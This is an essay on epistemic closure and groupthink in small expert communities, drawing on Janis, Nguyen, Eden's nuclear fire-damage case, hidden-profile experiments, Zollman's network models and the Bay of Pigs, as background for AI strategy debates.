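# Epistemic closure in small expert communities and its effect on AI strategy

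## How small groups of experts come to see too few options

Epistemic closure occurs when members of a group rely so heavily on one another's judgments that they no longer give contrary evidence and options a fair hearing. Small expert communities are prone to it. Their members have often trained in the same places, drawn on the same funders and become friends. These ties help them work together, but also make it hard for unfamiliar proposals to gain attention. This narrows the group's option set, meaning the courses of action it actually considers. Even a group that weighs its options carefully can choose badly if the best one never came up.

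The problem matters for AI strategy because evidence about future systems is thin and few people have the technical knowledge to advise on them. Much of the advice comes from two overlapping communities. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, forums and organisations mainly concerned with catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The AI policy community consists of the officials, think tanks, company staff and advisers who shape government decisions on AI. A group can be small without being closed, and its members may agree because they are right. The theories that help distinguish such agreement from closure come mostly from older cases in politics and war planning, where the outcome is known and the archives are at least partly open.

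### A phrase with two meanings

The phrase entered political argument on 26 March 2010, when the libertarian writer Julian Sanchez wrote in a blog post that the American conservative movement was "moving toward epistemic closure". Conservative blogs, radio programmes and Fox News promoted one another, and their audience could dismiss any conflicting report because it came from the liberal media. The audience judged an outlet to be liberal if it disagreed with the conservative ones. Sanchez thought this arrangement was fragile because insiders' criticism is harder to dismiss than outsiders'. The movement therefore had to portray its own dissidents as seeking the other side's approval.

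A month later, Sanchez added in *A Coda on Closure* (2010) that closure is a property of the whole system, and that the people in it need not be closed-minded. They may even be too willing to entertain outlandish ideas, as long as the ideas come from sources they trust. They also need not be isolated. Conservatives did see mainstream reporting, but they read it roughly as one reads North Korea's state news agency. A community of curious experts who argue often and meet many outsiders can therefore still be closed.

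Philosophers already used the term "epistemic closure" for a principle of logic. Marc Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states roughly that if you know P, and believe Q because P deductively implies Q, then you also know Q. For example, someone who knows that the meeting is on Tuesday knows that it is not on Wednesday. The principle has nothing to do with groups, and Sanchez said his use of the term was unrelated to it.

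### Expert networks, bubbles and echo chambers

Closure has political consequences when the group has influence over a government. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) called such a group an epistemic community, meaning a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policy in that domain requires. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging whether a claim is sound, and a practical project. Officials turn to them when they cannot work out for themselves what a chemical does to the ozone layer or how two nuclear powers might avoid a war. The experts give them an interpretation, which goes beyond raw data but is not certain. Once members hold posts inside ministries and international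 secretariats, their interpretation becomes part of how those bodies work.

None of this is a fault, and it is hard to see how a modern state could do without it. But Haas also reports that in negotiations over nuclear arms control, whaling, the ozone layer and trade in services, expert communities brought about the outcomes they preferred, and excluded others, by framing the issues at the outset. Shared standards of evidence are especially important because they allow members to set aside an objection that fails those standards without answering it. Quarrels inside the community are not much of a safeguard, because factions can dispute almost everything except their common ground. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) found that the American community of nuclear arms controllers was several factions with common ground against shared rivals.

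In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018) distinguishes two ways a community can lack outside voices, which people usually conflate. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear the other voices, often by accident. Nguyen imagines someone whose whole social network consists of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. They would keep this person up to date on opera and avant-garde art, but might never mention that the country was sliding into fascism. In an echo chamber, members have heard of the outsiders but distrust them as dishonest, malicious or incompetent. Members give one another unusually high credence, and to belong they must agree with certain core beliefs, including those that justify the distrust.

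Bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. Exposure to a missing argument can burst a bubble, since its members have no prior reason to reject the argument, but it may strengthen an echo chamber, whose members expected hostile arguments and have an explanation ready. Nguyen allows that a community can practise both kinds of exclusion in varying degrees, and expert communities probably do. Their distrust is usually mild and often sounds reasonable. Members may say that a critic has not read the literature, or works for a company with a product to sell. Because this is sometimes true, the problem is hard to recognise from inside.

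### Groupthink

Nguyen's two structures concern who listens to whom. The psychologist Irving Janis studied what people leave unsaid even when they listen to one another. He examined a series of American foreign-policy disasters, including the Bay of Pigs invasion, and concluded that stupidity could not explain them. His 1971 article *Groupthink* used that name for the thinking people fall into when the search for agreement so dominates a close-knit group that it tends to crowd out any "realistic appraisal" of the alternatives.

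Janis's 1982 book presents a fuller version of the theory as a causal chain, which James Rose (2011) sets out in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*. The chain begins with a cohesive group. Cohesion alone does not cause the harm, so Janis included faults in how the group is organised: isolation from outsiders, a leader who promotes a preferred answer, no tradition of methodical procedure, and members with similar backgrounds. The situation also contributes when an outside threat puts everyone under stress, or when a recent failure or moral dilemma has shaken the members' confidence.

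Under these conditions the members start to seek agreement for its own sake, and eight symptoms follow. They come to think the group invulnerable and its morality beyond question. They explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They keep quiet about their own doubts and take one another's silence for assent, so they believe they are unanimous. They put pressure on anyone who objects, and some act as "mindguards", shielding the leader from unwelcome information. These symptoms lead to defective decisions. The group surveys too few alternatives and objectives, neglects the risks of its choice, never reconsiders the options it rejected, searches poorly for information, favours information that suits it and makes no plan for failure. The first defect listed in the 1971 article is that the group discusses only a few courses of action, "often only two", without having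 surveyed the rest.

In Janis's account, an inner reluctance to create disunity keeps members of a close group quiet, not fear of punishment. Feeling more accepted should make members worry less about antagonising the leader, which by itself would make the group franker. But their reluctance to create disunity grows with closeness, and it inclines each member to believe that the favoured proposal is sound. A rule protecting dissenters from retaliation would do little to reduce this reluctance. Tolerating dissent may not help much either. Janis cites the historian James Thomson, who served in the State Department and the White House and recalled that Lyndon Johnson's advisers "domesticated" doubters about the Vietnam War. A doubter was welcome as long as he did not take his doubts outside or challenge the fundamental assumptions.

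The theory of groupthink is far more popular than its evidence warrants, and laboratory tests have given it mixed support at best. Ramon Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, complains that many people now apply the word to whatever happened in a group before a bad decision, which makes the explanation true by definition. Janis was stricter, writing in 1989 that practically all the symptoms had to be present, along with the conditions and the decision defects. He was also describing a small group making a grave decision under stress, so his theory is a poor fit for an omission that lasts forty years among people who mostly never met.

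### Blast, fire and the nuclear planners

For decades, American nuclear war planners calculated what a bomb's blast would destroy but left out what its fires would burn. Lynn Eden set out to explain why in *Whole World on Fire* (2004). The heat of a nuclear explosion ignites paper, wood and furnishings over a wide area, and the separate fires can merge into a mass fire, or firestorm. Eden gives the example of a 300-kiloton bomb bursting 1,500 feet above the Pentagon, which William Burr summarises in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (2004), a collection of declassified documents. The fire would cover some 40 to 65 square miles, considerably more than the blast would crush. On what Eden called a very conservative estimate, including fire doubles the calculated damage from a modern weapon.

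Eden's explanation is based on frames, the sets of assumptions that determine what the problem is, what counts as evidence and which solutions seem relevant. Thomas Hughes (2006), in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire*, quotes a passage from the book that also includes "constraints and requirements placed on possible solutions" in an organisation's frame. Frame lock-in occurs when people have built routines, careers, budgets and expertise on a frame, so that it persists even if no one would choose it afresh.

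The lock-in began with the Air Force's wartime doctrine of precision bombing, which focused attention on particular structures and the force needed to knock them down. Shortly after the war, the analysts concluded that fire depended on too many variables to predict. By the early 1950s, Air Force intelligence had a system of "vulnerability numbers" that predicted blast damage with considerable accuracy, and weapons tests kept improving it. The testers tried to keep fire from spoiling their measurements. Before a test in March 1953, for example, they made a house highly fire-resistant, and photographs of its destruction later became famous. Because the tests taught planners about blast but almost nothing about fire, the planners still knew too little about fire to include it.

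Recruitment had the same effect. In *Book Review on Fire*, the physicist Harold Brode (2005), who spent decades on blast before turning to fire, recalls that civil engineers with experience in structural dynamics helped devise the targeting method and that no comparable fire experts took part. In *Response to My Critics*, Eden (2006) describes more generally how an organisation's history and goals lead it to recruit certain kinds of practitioner, whose knowledge then settles into routines. A later analyst who followed the routine perfectly would leave out fire without ever deciding to.

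People inside the government knew enough to object. A 1952 study for the Air Force predicted that a five-megaton bomb would cause a firestorm out to four miles. When a new joint planning staff produced the first unified nuclear war plan in 1960, Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, thought that counting only blast had perhaps inflated the number of weapons required. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, wrote that there would certainly be many firestorms beyond the area of blast damage. George Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser, told President Eisenhower that the planners had neglected fire and fallout, and that their damage criteria led to "unnecessary and undesirable overkill". But the administration was about to leave office. In June 1961 the planning staff replied, in effect, that firestorms "may or may not occur", and the method did not change.

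Planners once came close to counting fire damage. In 1983 Brode and a colleague, Richard Small, argued in a study for the Defense Nuclear Agency that fire damage could be predicted about as reliably as blast damage, and further research produced a method for doing so. In the early 1990s Vice-Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director, cancelled the work. "To my mind, fire is gravy," Colley said, meaning that it only added to the destruction and nobody needed to measure it. That makes sense within the blast frame, which treats extra destruction as a bonus. But without fire damage, estimates of how many weapons the country needed, or how many civilians would die, were seriously incomplete. Eden describes a briefing on the war plan where a listener asked how many people it would kill. The officer answered that the subject was "counter-military operations" and went on with the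 slides.

Eden's critics do not dispute that fire was missing from the calculations, but they disagree about why. Hughes suspected that the planners found firestorms too horrible to contemplate or feared the public's revulsion. Eden had looked for signs of both and found none that mattered. Peter Zimmerman (2005), in a hostile review with the same title as Eden's book, *Whole World on Fire*, reads Eden as alleging a conspiracy. He sees only "government at work as usual", with poorly paid people under pressure, secrecy and inertia. Brode, who was there, also doubts there was a conspiracy. But this kind of inertia is close to what Eden means by a frame, so Zimmerman and Eden disagree less than his tone suggests.

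Zimmerman's better point is that no one could reliably calculate mass fires until the 1980s. A 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, likewise found no basis for estimating the probability of a mass fire, even after intense research. So for the first thirty years, planners had a respectable reason to call fire unpredictable. They had much less reason to treat its effects as zero, which Gates, Burke and Kistiakowsky objected to, or to put so little effort into studying it. Brode believes that equal effort on fire might have changed the early plans. Eden admits treating an unresolved scientific dispute as settled and accepts that the physics could turn out otherwise. The case is therefore good evidence of how an omission survives, but less so of how large the error was.

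### What twenty agreeing experts are worth

In 1965, practically every specialist in bomb damage used the blast method. How strongly their agreement supported the method depended on how it had come about. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's example of a reader who goes through a stack of identical newspapers and mistakenly grows more confident with each copy, though the copies after the first add no evidence. Selection can also make agreement uninformative. If someone who believes in the Paleo diet chooses advisers because they believe in it too, their agreement is guaranteed, even if each reached the view alone. An institute that hires people who share its outlook, or a funder that supports them, should discount their agreement for the same reason.

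Simple arithmetic shows how steep the discount can be. Let *n* judges estimate the same quantity, let their errors be of the same typical size, and take the average of their estimates. If the errors are independent, the high guesses and the low ones partly cancel, and the variance of the average (its expected squared error) is 1/*n* of a single judge's. If the errors have a common source, such as a textbook that everyone learned from, that part does not cancel however many judges there are. Write *r* for the correlation between the errors of any two judges, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the average is then (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times a single judge's, and the panel is only as accurate as a smaller panel of independent judges, whose number is

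*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The effective number of judges is the actual number divided by one plus *r* times the number of other judges, where *r* measures how much each judge's error repeats another's. Twenty judges count as twenty when *r* = 0 and as one when *r* = 1. When *r* = 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so they count as about 1.9.

Adding more people whose errors are correlated in the same way hardly helps. At *r* = 0.5, a hundred judges count as only 1.98 independent ones, and no number of them can count as more than two, because the ceiling is 1/*r*. Adding one equally skilled outsider whose errors are unrelated to the group's would raise the figure for a group of twenty from 1.9 to 2.9, but only if the group gave the outsider about a third of the weight. Few groups of that size would give a newcomer so much. Even with a modest correlation of *r* = 0.1, twenty judges count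 as about seven.

The formula is an idealisation. Real judges differ in skill, and nobody can observe a group's *r* directly. The formula also applies only to questions that someone has already asked. If the whole group has overlooked an option, there are no estimates of its merits to average.

### When agreement deserves trust

Consensus can still be evidence, because the *r* in the formula is the correlation between experts' errors, not between their opinions. Chemists agree about the composition of water because they are right about it, and their agreement doesn't show how correlated their errors would be if they made any. Dependence between experts is also not always a defect. Nguyen cites David Coady and Jennifer Lackey on climate science, where most scientists who accept the consensus have never analysed the data and rely on the specialists. The number of scientists who agree still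 carries some weight, because they have good reasons for choosing whom to rely on.

Philosophers disagree about whether epistemic bubbles and echo chambers are always bad for the people inside them. *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (2022) argues, against Lackey and several others, that they are, and that insiders should try to get out. Even if that is right, the insiders' beliefs may still be true. The extent of a group's agreement is therefore weak evidence of whether its view is correct, and it is more useful to look at how the group reached that view and how it responds to challenges. Useful tests are whether members can state the case for the option they rejected in terms its supporters would accept, whether they have made predictions that someone checked, and whether they know what evidence would change their minds and have ever changed them in response to evidence.

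Outside critics need the same scrutiny, because they may know less than the insiders or have interests of their own. Admiral Burke, for example, regarded the joint planning staff as an Air Force power grab and had institutional reasons to find fault with its work. An Air Force officer could have dismissed the complaint about firestorms as Navy politics. The officer would have been right that politics were involved, but the complaint could still have been valid.

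### Red teams and the questions to ask

Janis proposed nine precautions against groupthink, including outside experts who challenge the core members, separate groups working on the same question, a second meeting to reconsider the decision, and at least one devil's advocate at every session. A devil's advocate is a person or office assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe the objection, whereas authentic dissent comes from someone who holds the minority view. Organisations also set up decision red teams to test the assumptions and reasoning behind a plan or judgment.

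The term "red team" can be confusing in AI, because AI companies mostly use it for people who probe a model for harmful behaviour, for instance by trying to coax it into explaining how to make a weapon. Even excellent work of this kind can leave the company's strategy unexamined. A tester who finds that a model refuses every dangerous request still hasn't learned whether the company should be training a stronger one, or how fast.

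Judging whether closure narrowed a decision, and whether any of these remedies helped, requires asking the same questions of each case. The first is which options the group considered and which were missing. Almost any failure looks avoidable once somebody has thought of the alternative, so an option should count as missing only if someone had proposed it at the time or a comparable group had taken it up. The second question is what contrary knowledge existed inside the group, which the files may not show. In February 1957 an official at the Atomic Energy Commission wrote that the Pentagon had suppressed one of its own studies and destroyed every copy. The study had found that smaller bombs could do the job if planners counted all the effects. The remaining questions are who was in a position to object and what they would have risked, what remedy anyone tried, and what followed, both in the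 decision and in the world. The outcome alone doesn't show whether dissent was heard, because a group can give a dissenter a full hearing and reject the argument on its merits, or hear nobody and still be right.

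## Laboratory experiments on groupthink, unshared information and dissent

Psychologists running an experiment can set in advance which option is best and what each group member knows, because they write the evidence and choose who sees which part. Historians can rarely be sure of either when they study a past decision. But the experiments mostly use students, who meet once and are not affected by the decision.

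### Hidden profiles

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave students at Miami University descriptions of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight attractive attributes, B and C had four each, and each candidate had four unattractive ones. The students read the descriptions alone, noted a preference, handed the papers back and met in groups of four to choose. When everyone had read the full descriptions, 83% of 18 groups chose A. In 38 other groups, each student saw all of A's unattractive attributes but only two of the eight attractive ones, with a different two for each group member. Together, the four members had still received the full descriptions, and the experimenters had warned them that their descriptions might be incomplete and might differ. Only 18% of these groups chose A, less than the one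 third expected if they had chosen at random.

Discussion did not correct the error. Among students whose papers favoured B, support for B rose from 61% before the meeting to 75% after it. Students in the groups with divided information also remembered more of the winner's good points after the meeting than before. Seven of the 38 groups chose A, and each had by chance started with at least two members who already preferred A.

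Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus explain it with a smaller case, adapted here to three advisers choosing between plans A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, and all are equally important. All three advisers know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A. The other six facts for A are split among them, two each. Each adviser therefore knows three facts for A and four for B, and starts the discussion preferring B.

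The advisers could correct this by telling one another everything, but people in meetings mention only some of what they know, and they mention more of what supports their own preference. Suppose each adviser has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know for B and a 20% chance of mentioning any fact they know for A. All three advisers know every fact for B, so each of those facts comes up with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, and the group hears about three of the four. A fact for A that only one adviser knows has a 20% chance of coming up. Each adviser lacks four of the facts for A and hears 0.8 of them on average, which brings their total to 3.8, against 4 for B. A typical adviser therefore still prefers B, having heard most of the case for it again, even though nobody has lied, bullied anyone or hidden a doubt. If the advisers had mentioned facts for A as readily as facts for B, each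 would have heard 1.6 new ones on average, and A would have come out slightly ahead.

The result has held up well. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012), by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, combined 65 studies. According to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. Larger groups talked longer and spent more of that time on what everyone already knew.

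Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, report two correlations from the same meta-analysis. The share of members' unique information that the group mentioned correlated with decision quality at *r* = 0.56, which is large for this kind of research. The share of the discussion spent on unique information correlated at only 0.25. Statistically, the two measures account for about 31% and 6% of the variation in decision quality. Mentioning a fact once seems to matter more than dwelling on it. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, likewise concluded that groups fail mainly because they pool too little information of any kind, and less because they favour the facts they share.

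But pooling all the information would not be enough. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) tested people individually. Each participant first read a misleading selection of facts about some job candidates, then the record of a discussion that included every fact. Most still missed the best candidate, because they gave more weight to facts that fitted their first impression. Faulmüller and colleagues (2010) estimated that this effect alone would make almost half of all groups fail, even if they shared all the relevant facts. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, also found that people rated an option higher when they had heard its merits more often, even after an explicit warning to ignore repetition.

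People also make worse decisions when they know what their colleagues prefer. In experiments from 2010 that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 61% of participants found the best option when they didn't know the others' preferences, compared with 28% of those who did. Those who knew did worse even when one of the preferences they saw was for the right answer. Groups meeting face to face succeeded 40% of the time if they exchanged facts before preferences, and 7% if they began with preferences. People in a small professional community are normally in the less successful condition, because they usually know one another's positions before a meeting starts.

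### From students to professionals

Students choosing an imaginary president have little reason to try hard. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) therefore paid participants according to their choice and gave them all the same reasons to value each option, but most groups still chose the inferior one.

Experience doesn't seem to help much either. Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, ran a hidden profile task with 141 paid board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, who met in threes to choose a candidate for a management post. Eight other board members had seen the complete files beforehand, and all eight picked the same candidate. Of the 42 groups that reached a decision, only eight (19%) chose that candidate. When at least two of the three members began with the same preference,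 the group followed it 83% of the time. The board members were fairly confident in their choices and thought they had weighed the alternatives well, but neither belief was significantly related to whether they were right. *Zoom and its Discontents*, an essay on group decisions in children's heart medicine, cites similar findings for clinical teams, which made significantly more wrong diagnoses when the case contained a hidden profile.

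These studies are good evidence that the effect is not limited to undergraduates, though they probably overstate its size. The Dutch board members had ten minutes to memorise the files and fifteen to decide, without notes, and nobody told them that their information differed. Real colleagues usually know who the specialist is and can go back to the documents. But the experiments also simplified the task by giving each fact equal weight and guaranteeing that one answer was best. In strategy, the facts depend on one another, which gives groups another way to miss the best answer. Siebe (2024), in *Modelling the prevalence of hidden profiles with complex argument structures*, shows by simulation that a hidden profile can arise from how arguments bear on each other, even among people who have no information in common.

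### Tests of groupthink

These groups did not have to be close for their discussions to fail, but Janis's theory also claims that closeness helps cause bad decisions. To test this, experimenters have had to create closeness in an afternoon. In 1978 John Courtright told some first-year undergraduates that he had matched them for compatibility and others that they would probably not like one another. He then asked them how the University of Iowa should recruit students. Among groups told to cooperate and hurry, those told they were compatible disagreed less. He found no other significant effect.

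In *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser (1998) reviewed eleven laboratory studies of groupthink and found little or no support for the idea that cohesion causes its symptoms. In three of the studies, members of cohesive groups even censored themselves less than members of looser ones. Esser also cites a 1994 meta-analysis by Brian Mullen and colleagues, which combined nine studies and found no overall relation between cohesion and decision quality. It did find some sign that cohesion harmed decisions in large groups held together by personal liking rather than commitment to the task.

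Friends may even do better than strangers on hidden profiles. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups of three to identify the suspect in a fictional crime. Strangers did best when everyone held the same clues. But when individual members held critical clues that the others lacked, groups containing people who knew each other did best, because they pooled their clues. Friendships within an expert community are therefore poor evidence that it is closed, although the participants in this experiment did not have careers or reputations that depended on their answer.

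Directive leadership has a much better record as a predictor. In a 1977 experiment, Matie Flowers trained some leaders to press for their own solution and others to invite discussion. Groups with the first kind of leader suggested fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Carrie Leana (1985) found that when directive leaders stated their preference early, groups tended to adopt it, although members privately agreed with it less. These experiments are especially useful for understanding which options groups consider, because the groups had to think of their own solutions, whereas in most hidden-profile studies the experimenter provides the complete list. In one study in Esser's review, however, groups considered more alternatives when the leader promoted a favourite.

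Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, were not very impressed even by the findings on leadership. A leader who prevents open discussion of alternatives will almost by definition get an incomplete survey of them, so the supposed cause and effect overlap. They found that nobody had tested groupthink theory in full, no study had produced results wholly consistent with it, and every experiment had used students working on hypothetical or simulated problems. Nearly two decades later, Rose reported that researchers had still adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables.

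Defenders of the theory reply that the laboratory groups were hardly groups. Marlene Turner and colleagues (1992) tried to create more realistic ones by giving groups a label, having members discuss what they had in common, and threatening to show a video of any poor performance to training classes. Cohesive groups under this threat made poor decisions, as Janis would predict, but so did groups with neither cohesion nor a threat. In a further experiment, threatened groups made better decisions if they had an excuse ready in case they failed. This result fits Janis's view that people seek agreement to relieve stress, but it falls well short of confirming his causal chain.

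Robert Baron drew a different conclusion from the failed tests in *So Right It's Wrong* (2005). He argued that Janis was right about the symptoms of groupthink but overstated how special the circumstances must be. Self-censorship, pressure on dissenters, contempt for rival groups and a drift towards more extreme positions appear in ordinary groups doing unimportant things, without a crisis or close bonds. On Baron's account, these symptoms require only that members identify with the group, that the group has a recognisable view, and that members have some doubt about their own ability to judge the question. Experts advising on a technology that doesn't exist yet would often meet all three conditions.

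If Baron is right, successful groups would also show the symptoms, so finding them after a disaster is weak evidence about its cause. Aldag and Fuller report a count by Clark McCauley that raises a similar doubt about the conditions that supposedly cause groupthink. McCauley compared six historical decisions classed as groupthink with two that were not, using the six conditions that varied among them. The groupthink decisions had 21 of a possible 36 conditions (58%), and the others had 5 of a possible 12 (42%). The conditions did not cleanly separate the two kinds of decision, though eight decisions are too few to be strong evidence.

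### Assigned advocates and real dissenters

The easiest remedy is to appoint somebody to object. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, covers experiments on two ways of doing so. A devil's advocate only attacks the proposed plan, whereas in dialectical inquiry someone builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions and the two sides debate. Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation alone. Dialectical inquiry had no reliable advantage over the recommendation alone, which is a little surprising, since it is the method that requires a second plan.

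Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared assigned objectors with sincere ones in two 2001 papers, *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* and *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*. Participants discussed a problem with someone who argued for a minority position, either sincerely or as an assigned role. The sincere dissenter stimulated more original thinking. After listening to a devil's advocate, people tended to think up further arguments for what they already believed. The researchers tried three versions of the role, and the sincere dissenter did better than all of them. They measured the thoughts and solutions that people produced, so the experiments don't show that sincere dissent leads to the right decision.

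These findings are compatible with Schwenk's because the comparisons differ. An assigned advocate can improve on unchallenged advice and still be less effective than a colleague who sincerely disagrees. The advocate's task is harder in hidden-profile experiments, because the group has to find a particular answer that its members' own information counts against. Nicholson and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which each member of a group of three argued for a different candidate. More unshared information came out, but decisions did not improve. In another experiment, from 2013, groups with a devil's advocate made better choices but reported more personal friction.

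Coffeng and colleagues tried two procedures on their board members. In some groups, members drew lots to decide which candidate each would represent, and other groups filled in a table of pluses and minuses. Three of 21 groups with a procedure found the best candidate, compared with five of 21 without one. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers assigned the procedures by meeting, so the comparison is rough. The groups with a procedure were nevertheless more convinced that they had weighed the pros and cons properly. An organisation that adopts such an exercise may become more confident in its decisions without making better ones.

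In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested the effect of real disagreement by comparing groups according to what their members preferred before they met. Groups that began in agreement on a wrong option hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began in disagreement found it significantly more often, even when no member had preferred it at the start, and more often still when at least one had. It made no difference whether one member dissented or everyone disagreed. Disagreement helped mainly because the groups discussed the question more intensively, and only partly because the discussion was less biased.

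Other experiments are less encouraging. Stasser and Titus tried to split some of their groups between B and C, expecting the conflict to bring out the case for A, but only 12% of those groups chose A. In seven of the groups of Dutch board members, all three members started with different preferences, and none of these groups found the best candidate. Seven groups in a hurried exercise are weaker evidence than a study designed to test the question, but disagreement clearly doesn't guarantee success. It helps by prolonging the search, so it probably needs time to work. The study also implies a problem for any group that recruits people who share its outlook, because the group may have no dissenters left when someone wants one in a meeting.

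Nicholson and colleagues list several simpler measures that have improved both information exchange and the final choice in at least one experiment. These include ranking every option instead of just naming a favourite, and telling the group which member knows about what. Groups with a norm of critical thinking also did better than groups with a norm of consensus. Nicholson and colleagues then tested a measure similar to a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. They asked groups to imagine that the person they had just chosen to hire had turned out badly, list the reasons and reconsider. Across two studies, this improved both information exchange and decision quality. They knew of no earlier experimental test of the premortem, although organisations were already using it.

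Experiments on accountability have had mixed results. In a 1991 experiment that Esser reviews, groups that expected to answer for their decision found it harder to agree, spread influence more evenly and decided better. In a hidden-profile study that Nicholson and colleagues cite, accountability to an outside audience improved neither the discussion nor the decision. The tasks may explain the difference, since expecting an audit can make people more careful with the evidence they have but doesn't give them information that a colleague hasn't shared.

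### When less communication helps

All these experiments involved a few people in a room, whereas an expert community may consist of hundreds who mostly read one another's results. The evidence on these larger communities comes from simulations. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman asked whether scientists do better when everyone sees everyone else's findings at once.

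His model is easiest to follow with doctors choosing between two treatments. The old treatment is known to work half the time. The new one works slightly more or slightly less often, but nobody knows which. Each doctor starts with a randomly chosen degree of belief that the new treatment is better. In every round, the doctors give a batch of patients whichever treatment they currently think is better, then use Bayes' rule to revise their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to. Doctors who use the old treatment learn nothing new, because its success rate is already known. So if every doctor comes to think the new treatment is worse, the trials stop, and the community can never discover that it was wrong.

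To illustrate what the links do, suppose the new treatment succeeds 55% of the time if it is better and 45% if it is worse. Under Bayes' rule, each success multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same number. Suppose it really is better, but the first three doctors to try it are unlucky. They treat ten patients each and have three, four and four successes, or 11 out of 30. Results at least that bad happen about one time in thirty. Because there are eight more failures than successes, the odds are divided by 1.22⁸, or about five.

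If all the doctors are linked, they all see the thirty results. A doctor who began 80% confident in the new treatment, with odds of 4 to 1, now has odds of 0.8 to 1 and is only 45% confident. If nobody began more confident than that, the whole community drops the better treatment for good. If the doctors are instead linked in a ring, each sees only two neighbours' results besides her own. The doctor who began 80% confident had four successes with her own patients, and her neighbours are using the old treatment. Her odds fall only to 2.7 to 1, which leaves her 73% confident, so she keeps using the new treatment, and her later patients will probably correct the error.

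In Zollman's simulations, fully linked communities settled on an answer fastest, but communities linked in a ring were more likely to settle on the right one. His *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) describes how most researchers abandoned the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers after a large 1954 study found no bacteria in the human stomach. The hypothesis proved correct three decades later. Zollman also found that stubborn people can protect an option, as sparse links do, because they keep testing it after others have abandoned it. But a community with both sparse links and stubborn members may stay divided long after the evidence has settled the question.

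Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They ran the model over a wider range of conditions and found that sparse links help only when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few investigators, each gathers little data per round, and the two options are nearly equal. On easier problems, fully linked communities are just as reliable and reach the answer sooner. If the doctors had a thousand patients each instead of ten, three of them would almost never get results that misleading, so there would be no reason to keep the results from anyone.

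The reply leaves Zollman's mechanism intact but removes any general case for restricting communication, because anyone proposing a restriction would first have to know that the problem is hard. Questions of AI strategy do look hard in this sense, since they have few specialists and thin evidence. However, they rarely come with repeated trials and a clear count of successes, which the model requires. Every doctor in the model also knows of both treatments from the first round, so it can explain how a community abandons a good option too early, but not how it fails to think of one.

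## The Bay of Pigs and the Cuban missile crisis

Janis based his theory partly on comparing two decisions about Cuba. In April 1961 President John F. Kennedy and his advisers approved an invasion that collapsed within three days. Eighteen months later, a group whose membership Janis called "essentially the same" dealt with the discovery of Soviet nuclear missiles on the island, and the crisis ended without a war. Janis credited the improvement to changes Kennedy had made in how his advisers worked. Documents and tapes released later support parts of his account and contradict others.

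### The invasion plan

The invasion began in January 1960 as a CIA plan to train fewer than thirty Cuban exiles to join the underground opposition to Fidel Castro, according to *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, a Harvard teaching case (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998). By November Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, had decided that there was no organised underground to join, and he switched most of the recruits to training for a landing. He thought of this as an internal change and did not consult President Eisenhower at the time. Kennedy therefore inherited a half-built invasion force. It grew to about 1,400 men, who were to land in a country with an army of 32,000 and a militia of at least 200,000.

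A force this small could win only if Cubans rose against Castro once it had a foothold. If they did not, the men were supposed to escape into the Escambray mountains and fight on as guerrillas. The planners also assumed the United States could plausibly deny its part in the operation.

Trying to keep the invasion deniable damaged the rest of the plan. The CIA had first planned to land near Trinidad, a town close to the mountains and supposedly hostile to Castro. On 11 March Kennedy rejected this as too conspicuous, and the planners had four days to find a quieter place with an airstrip, so that their bombers could appear to have taken off inside Cuba. They chose the Bay of Pigs. It was eighty miles from the mountains, behind swamps, and had few inhabitants who could join an uprising. To keep the American role small, Bissell cut the first air strike to less than half its planned size, and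 Kennedy cancelled the second on the eve of the landing. Castro's remaining planes sank the ships carrying most of the ammunition. The State Department's *Memorandum No. 2 From the Cuba Study Group to President Kennedy* (1961), part of the official inquiry, named the resulting shortage as the immediate cause of defeat.

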